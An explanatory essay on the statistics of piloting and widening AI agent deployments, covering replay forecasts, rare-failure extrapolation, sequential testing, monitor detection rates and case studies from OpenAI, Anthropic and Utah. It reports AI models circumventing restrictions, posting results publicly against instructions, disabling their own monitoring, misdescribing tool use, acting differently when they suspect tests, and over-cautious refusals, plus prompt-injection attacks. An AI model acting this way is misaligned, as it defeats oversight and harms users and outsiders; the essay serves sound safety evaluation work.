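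Wider permissions can turn a minor mistake into a severe one. Deleting the wrong table in a test copy of a database wastes an afternoon, but the same command on the live database could stop the business. The pilot has about 160 harmful actions in eight weeks, so the larger deployment would have about 16,000 in the same period at the same rate. If the new permissions made 2% of those severe, the deployment would have about 320 severe incidents.

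Users adapt as well. After several good weeks, they may check less of the agent's work and give it larger tasks. They may also learn to write clearer instructions, so their adaptation could raise or lower the rate.

Attackers have more to gain from a larger deployment. Planting instructions on a web page may not be worth the effort when only 50 people's agents might read them, but it could be with 5,000, and an attack that works once can be repeated. If nobody attacked the pilot, its data are almost useless for estimating how often attacks would succeed.

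The model itself may change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four releases of GPT-5 models. Hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 replies to 38.0, then 17.8, then 39.0. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within the life of one release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three other things to watch after release, any of which can change while the model stays the same: what the agent has stored or retrieved, the versions of its tools, and its surroundings and workload.

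The agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of ordinary conversations, but in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. A pilot built on real work should be closer to the ordinary conversations. But if the agent often runs into blocks or sees notices that staff are reading its transcripts, it may be more careful during the pilot than after release. The company could compare how often the agent's written reasoning mentions monitoring in each period.

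### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An operator can partly test the effect of a model update before applying it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release, then checks the forecast by grading real conversations with the released model the same way.

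The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. One kind of misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

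The forecasts were most useful when a behaviour's rate changed substantially. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

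Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect, but the deployments were successive versions of the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a sudden change in what a model can do, and giving a pilot agent new permissions is that kind of change.

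OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The clean pilot's upper limit for severe incidents is 3.75 per million actions, or about one in 267,000, so these incidents could be too rare for a replay of similar size to measure.

When a behaviour never appears, Williams and colleagues still need a forecast above zero. They add half a case to the count, which gives this estimate for K cases in N replies:

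(K + ½) / (N + 1)

For the clean pilot, the formula gives about 0.6 severe incidents per million actions, or 50 in the larger deployment. Because no incidents were observed, this estimate depends almost entirely on the decision to add half a case, so it has little value as a prediction.

It takes even more data to rule out a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They could be confident of getting ten examples only if the true rate was at least one in 35,000. By the same standard, a new problem in the pilot could occur 25 times per million actions and still go unnoticed. At that rate, the larger deployment would have about 2,000 cases.

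### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore used a model to imitate the tools. The company replayed 120,000 transcripts of its employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The imitating model had access to the original session and could run commands in a copy of the code from that time. It could also look up past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to some network services.

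To test whether the imitation was realistic, OpenAI showed another model one real ending and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier work, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also roughly the same as in real use.

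That is an easier test than forecasting a new model. A record of the original session helps most when the new agent takes similar steps, and Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the agent takes different ones. The imitation is therefore likely to be least reliable when the new agent behaves unexpectedly, which is the behavior a safety team most wants to know about.

The company in the invented pilot could replay its own transcripts before each model update. That would test the new model on the pilot's tasks, but not on work or permissions that the pilot never included. Public data could fill some of the gaps. Williams and colleagues also tried replaying public chats from 2023 and 2024, which raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This result may not hold for agents because it comes from chats.

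### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

A replay counts only the failures that happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that also uses near misses. A model that appears to refuse a request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model complies with a given request. A larger deployment will probably include requests with a higher p than any in the test, and the method estimates how much higher.

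It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like record floods, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S is the share of requests that score above ψ, then:

ln S = aψ + b

This is a straight line. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests. In the simplified example below, the first two probabilities are measurements and the others come from extending the line:

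| How rare the request is | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3% |

A test of 1,000 requests might contain no harmful answers at all, yet the trend would be a warning about a deployment with 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 requests would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They used models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than generating thousands of answers. They also assumed that the test and the deployment contained the same kinds of requests.

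Later work shows that the forecasts depend heavily on that assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

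Schwarzer and Niekum explain one way this can happen. Suppose one message in 100 million is likely to make the model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million messages will probably contain no such message, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary messages, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the rare ones. To address this, the researchers train the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This improved the forecasts, but they tried it only on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

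Angell and colleagues got better results on an easier problem. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, they counted each occurrence as one hundredth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

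But the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and a random split would usually have put versions of the same request in both groups. The company in the invented pilot needs to forecast for a deployment 100 times larger, with users it has never seen. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, as activation probes do.

Other methods measure rare failures with fewer tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, concentrated on the maths problems that models were most likely to get wrong, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, broke a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one long answer in ten is very long, and one very long answer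 in ten is extreme, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extreme answer. They needed as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's internals. But their prompts were artificial, and they say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

An operator that has decided which inputs to test can therefore measure rare failures with fairly little effort, but it can't use these methods to predict which inputs the larger deployment will receive.

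### Looking at the data more than once

Most operators look at the results before a pilot ends, and each look adds another chance of a false finding. Suppose the company uses a standard test that produces a false finding 5% of the time. If it runs the test at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one result is significant, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. Five tests on separate data would raise it to 23%, but the increase is smaller here because each test reuses the earlier data.

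Restarting a pilot creates the same problem. If severe incidents occur at 3.75 per million actions, an eight-week pilot has only a 5% chance of being clean. But if the company responds to each failure with a fix that doesn't work and then starts again, it has a 23% chance of getting a clean pilot within five attempts. It would be wrong to present that pilot without disclosing the failed ones.

If the company knows in advance that it will check the data five times, it can keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5% by using a stricter significance level of about 1.6% at each check. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" methods, which remain reliable even if an operator checks whenever it likes and stops for any reason.

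The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, works on a similar principle. Suppose the company would accept an agent that misleads its user in 0.1% of sessions, but not one that does so in 1%. People read sessions one at a time and update a ratio, which starts at 1. The ratio is the probability of the results so far at the 1% rate divided by their probability at the 0.1% rate. A misleading session is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. An honest session multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

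The company stops the test and rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 20, or accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20. If no sessions are misleading, the company accepts the agent after 332 sessions. With one misleading session, acceptance requires 586 honest ones. Two misleading sessions within the first 179 are enough to reject the agent.

Repeated looks do no harm because the ratio behaves like a fair bet. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is:

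0.999 × (0.99/0.999) + 0.001 × 10 = 1

The ratio therefore does not rise on average. Because it starts at 1, it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the company checks it after every session. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of accepting an agent with a 1% rate.

Having people read 332 long transcripts is expensive, and an AI model could do much of the reading. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to choose the source of each piece of evidence. For each case, the method can use a model's verdict, ask a person directly, or get the model's verdict and then ask a person. It chooses the option that gives the most useful evidence for its cost.

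Suppose a model catches 80% of misleading sessions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A session cleared by the model provides almost four fifths as much evidence as one cleared by a person. A flag raises the ratio to only 1.13 times its previous value, because most flags are false. If a person then confirms the flag, the ratio rises to ten times its value before the flag. People should therefore check the flags and leave most of the cleared sessions alone. If they find no misleading sessions, the company can accept the agent after about 414 sessions, of which people will have read about 21.

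This works only if the company knows the model's error rates. If the model actually caught 40% of misleading sessions, the evidence from those 414 sessions would lower the ratio only to about 1/4.5, well short of 1/20. Ham and colleagues therefore have both the model and people judge an initial set of cases to estimate the model's error rates, and they allow for uncertainty in those estimates. They also fix the total number of cases in advance and specify another test to use if the cases run out before the ratio reaches either limit. In their simulations, the method cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper.

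Sequential tests suit fairly common problems, such as misleading answers or needless deletions, but they cannot make up for a lack of data on severe incidents. To distinguish a rate of one per million actions from one per ten million with the same limits, the company would need about 3.3 million clean actions. At the pilot's pace, that would take 33 weeks, and the agent, its users and its tools would have to stay much the same throughout.

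## Deciding whether to widen, hold or pause a deployment

Even if a pilot has no severe incidents, a deployment 100 times larger could have hundreds, so operators usually have to choose the next step without enough data to be sure. An operator can widen the deployment, hold it at its current size while gathering evidence or fixing a problem, or pause it. Before the pilot starts, the operator should write down which results will lead to which decision. Otherwise, people who want a wider release can decide afterward that a disappointing result was good enough.

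### What to settle before the pilot starts

A limit on harm is of little use until people agree on how to grade harm. Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. An operator should also grade the harm an action could have done, because a destructive command that fails by luck is as much a warning as one that works.

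The operator then needs to set a minimum exposure and should count it in sessions, users and kinds of work. Even a pilot as long as eight weeks reveals little about database work if hardly anyone asked the agent to touch a database.

The plan should set limits on both harm and misses, because an operator cannot estimate how much harm an agent does without knowing how much the monitoring misses. Both limits should apply to the pessimistic end of each estimated range, or a very small pilot could pass by luck. The plan should also show that reviewers can handle the number of flags expected at the next deployment size.

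A severe incident, a gap in the logs or an agent disabling part of its own monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did, should force a pause without discussion. For more common kinds of harm, the operator can set a threshold for pausing. In the invented pilot, reviewers with 25 hours a week recognise about ten harmful actions a week. If the company paused whenever they recognised 20 or more in a week, it would pause by chance about once in 290 weeks. If harm doubled, the rule would trigger in about half of all weeks. These figures assume that cases are independent, so the company should group related cases before counting them.

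Finally, one named person should make the decision, with a deputy for absences, since a committee can let a deployment grow because nobody objected. For the same reason, the deployment should hold if neither has decided by the agreed date.

### What a fall in alerts means

A week with few flags can mean that the agent is safe or that the monitor is poor, and the total number of flags is almost useless for telling which. About 400 of the pilot's 417 weekly flags are false alarms, so an agent that stopped doing harm would still produce about 400. If the total fell to 200, better behaviour could not be the main reason. More likely, someone raised the threshold, the work changed, or some of the agent's actions stopped reaching the monitor.

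The number of confirmed harmful actions is more informative, but a fall in it is also ambiguous. If it fell from ten a week to five, the agent might be taking half as many harmful actions, or the system might be catching half as large a share of them. Seeded test cases can distinguish the two. If reviewers still recognise 48% of seeded cases, five confirmed actions suggest a true total of about ten. If they now recognise only 24%, the true total is still about 21.

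| Measurement | If the agent is safer | If the monitoring is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases caught | No change | Fewer |
| False alarms | Little change | Often fewer |
| Harmless marked actions found in the monitor's records | No change | Fewer, if coverage is the problem |
| Harm reported by users and outsiders | Less | The same or more |

If a monitor misses only one new kind of harm, its scores on the first three measurements might not fall. The operator would then have to rely on outside reports and random audits, which are poor at finding rare harm.

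### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing its internal use of a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the material, but outsiders had already used it in their own work. Even if only employees can give the agent tasks during a pilot, its actions can therefore still affect people outside the company.

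After pausing use of the model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that read the whole session and could pause it, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

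The sequence is sensible, particularly the return to limited access instead of a wider release, but the evidence for restarting is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many actions it caught, and it tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them. Incidents that the designers had never seen would be a harder test. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so an uneventful replay could be partly due to chance.

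The severity judgement is also debatable. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine. It did nothing because it timed out. It might belong in a higher category if graded by what it could have done.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the work should continue. The user has a reason to say yes because they want the task finished. If a user overrides several pauses in one session, somebody else should probably make the next decision.

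OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, so the replay results may no longer hold.

### Auto mode from preview to default

Anthropic first released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, and planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within days. Users had to turn it on, and administrators could disable it. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

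On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. The company planned to switch these customers within about a month, but in an update on 22 October it still said it would email Enterprise administrators before their default changed. The same update extended the default to most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

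The August step mainly affected people who had never chosen auto mode. Most evidence from real use came from people who had chosen it, and the two groups may work differently.

Anthropic judged auto mode by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its evidence was a study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and a comparison of flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. In that comparison, serious unrequested harm (level 7 or above) appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. Auto mode also had the lower rate at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

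Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions, about six would contain serious harm. If they flagged 300 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions ran longer and included more actions that could be flagged, about seven would. Auto mode would then have the higher rate across all sessions despite its lower percentage among flagged ones. This happens once auto-mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or how much harm occurred in unflagged sessions.

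Users also chose their own mode. Anyone who followed Anthropic's March advice used auto mode where there was no live database to damage, which would lower the rate of serious harm whatever the monitor did. But some people may have chosen auto mode for their longest and hardest tasks, which would make it look worse than it is. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

A staged release is an easy way to measure the effect of a change. Anthropic could have changed the default for a random half of accounts on 14 August and for the rest two weeks later. It could then have compared serious harm per 1,000 sessions over those two weeks between the two groups, which would have differed only in the default.

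Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show very little about what the monitor added.

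This evidence reasonably supports changing the default for people who would otherwise click through prompts or skip them. The case is weaker for companies whose staff carefully review commands on live systems, so letting Enterprise customers wait was a good decision. Because the August announcement does not list any limits that Anthropic set beforehand, outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept auto mode optional.

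### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has a pilot with published conditions for advancing. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. The system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial photographs and questionnaire answers. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time.

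ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a sample, plus every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

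Published accounts differ on the reviews in the last stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample, while ABC News reports a sample of 10% each month. To advance, the company must reach 95% agreement with the doctors, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval.

The first two stages are small. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases with no errors, and about 0.6% after 500. If 1% of prescriptions caused serious harm, the first 100 would have a 37% chance of including no harmful ones. In the third stage, a 10% sample would have only a 65% chance of including at least one of ten bad prescriptions, although complaints about side effects should reveal some of those it missed.

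That is probably acceptable for an acne cream, because most mistakes would be minor and reversible, but it would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Utah's earlier trial with the company Doctronic, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, uses larger groups. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper limits on the error rate would be about 1.2% and 0.3%.

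The acne pilot's target of agreement in 95 out of 100 cases is more demanding than it looks, because a system that doctors would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching it. But Nolla already reports more than 96% agreement in real cases, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. So the target is slightly below what the company already expected to achieve.

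The definition of agreement can also determine whether a pilot meets its threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the trial's first five months. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Only the second figure would meet a 95% threshold. The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

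After seven months, the Doctronic trial was still in its first phase, and doctors had judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew a prescription too cautious. The company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results should not count towards the next phase, because the adjusted system could make different mistakes.

In an April letter, Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic trial's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the trial only after launch. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 board members signed the letter. Officials did not suspend the trial, but they set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop the acne pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, so the system may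 still need federal approval as a medical device.

### Learning by deploying

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from gradual, repeated deployment as a core principle. The July pause is good evidence for this approach, because the same failures would have reached many more people if the company had released the model to everyone at once.

Widening a deployment to learn about failures still exposes people to them. Nolla's patients give informed consent, but customers whose records an agent can delete usually have no say. An operator can reduce this exposure by first using every method that puts nobody at risk, such as seeded cases and replays, and widening only to learn what those methods cannot reveal.

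In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi grants that learning through deployment has big advantages but warns that it may fail in the most dangerous situations, when something changes abruptly. Gradual widening works best when small, repairable failures come before large ones. If the first serious failure destroys the only copy of a company's data, the operator learns of the risk too late to prevent the loss. For that kind of harm, the number of users matters less than whether the agent's permissions make it possible.

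The other main objection is that developers judge their own pilots. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people know the system best, but they belong to the organisation that gains from a release. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest with auto mode. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the feature complete about 25% more code changes, a gain that appeals to customers whether or not the monitor is good enough.

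Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs tested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic could not prepare for, but they had no power over the release, and Anthropic published the results itself. Utah gives outsiders more control, because Nolla cannot move to the next stage without the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan and allows the company to share anonymised data with auditors the state has vetted. The company also cannot disclaim liability for harm the system causes.

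Even so, much of the state's routine information comes from Nolla. The office's director told KSL that the company's monthly reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. If the company misses an error, the state may never learn of it unless auditors examine cases themselves.

Published criteria are harder to change afterwards. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying models with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, but people can disagree indefinitely about what is sufficient. A separate OpenAI governance framework explains how the company's practices fit California's and the EU's rules, so regulators can compare its conduct with what it published. Utah's 95% criterion is easier to check than whether risks have been sufficiently minimised. But thezvi warns that a company can satisfy safety requirements on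 paper while defeating their purpose, and the two Doctronic figures show how much a precise number can leave open to interpretation. A useful criterion must also specify who judges the cases, which cases count and how to treat disagreements.

### A decision for the invented pilot

Suppose the invented company set the conditions below before its pilot. It can carry out 150 reviews a week. It has run 100 seeded cases through the whole system, and reviewers recognised 48 of them. The true recognition rate could plausibly be as low as 38%.

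| Condition for widening | Result after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 sessions from at least 50 users | 4,000 sessions from 50 users |
| No severe incident | None found |
| At most 30 harmful actions a week for every 50 users | 27, if the system recognises only 38% |
| At least 35% of harmful actions recognised, on the pessimistic estimate | 38% |
| At least 35% still recognised at the next size | 26% with twice the users and the same reviewers |

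The 35% limit is low, but at that detection rate, a problem that recurs seven times has a 95% chance of being caught at least once if misses are independent. The pilot meets the first four conditions but not the last, so the company should hold the deployment for now.

It should then change one thing at a time. If it doubled the number of users and halved the reviews at the same time, the true number of harmful actions would rise from 21 to 42 a week, but reviewers would recognise about seven instead of ten, so the deployment would appear safer.

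With 100 users, the monitor would produce about 834 flags a week, and 150 reviews would not cover all the high-scoring ones. Paying for 50 hours of review instead of 25 would restore detection to its present level. The company could then double the number of users, with an upper limit of about 12 severe incidents over the next eight weeks, compared with 625 if it expanded immediately to 100 times the size. If no severe incidents were found at any step and the work stayed similar, the limit for each further doubling would fall towards six, because the evidence would grow almost as fast as the deployment. The seventh doubling, starting 48 weeks after the pilot ended, would take the deployment past 100 times its original size.

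If the company keeps the same 50 users but lets the agent change live databases, and this makes 2% of harmful actions severe, it should expect about three severe incidents in eight weeks. If the agent makes 30 such changes a week, a person could approve each one in about five hours a week. Reviewers who stop 80% of the harmful changes would cut the expected number to about 0.6, which still leaves nearly an even chance of at least one severe incident. The company should therefore first make the damage repairable, for example with tested backups. The agent's clean record also doesn't cover database changes. Even eight clean weeks with the new permission would include only 240 of them, and up to 1.25% of such changes could still cause a severe incident.

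The company could reduce review by dropping the 50 weekly reviews of lower-scoring flags, while keeping users and permissions unchanged. Reviewers would then recognise about 46% of harmful actions instead of 48%, with a pessimistic estimate of 36%, so the pilot would still meet its limit. This would save about eight hours a week, which is worthwhile if the average harmful action costs less than about $1,300. Cutting to 75 reviews a week would reduce detection to about 34% even on the central estimate, so the rule would not allow it.
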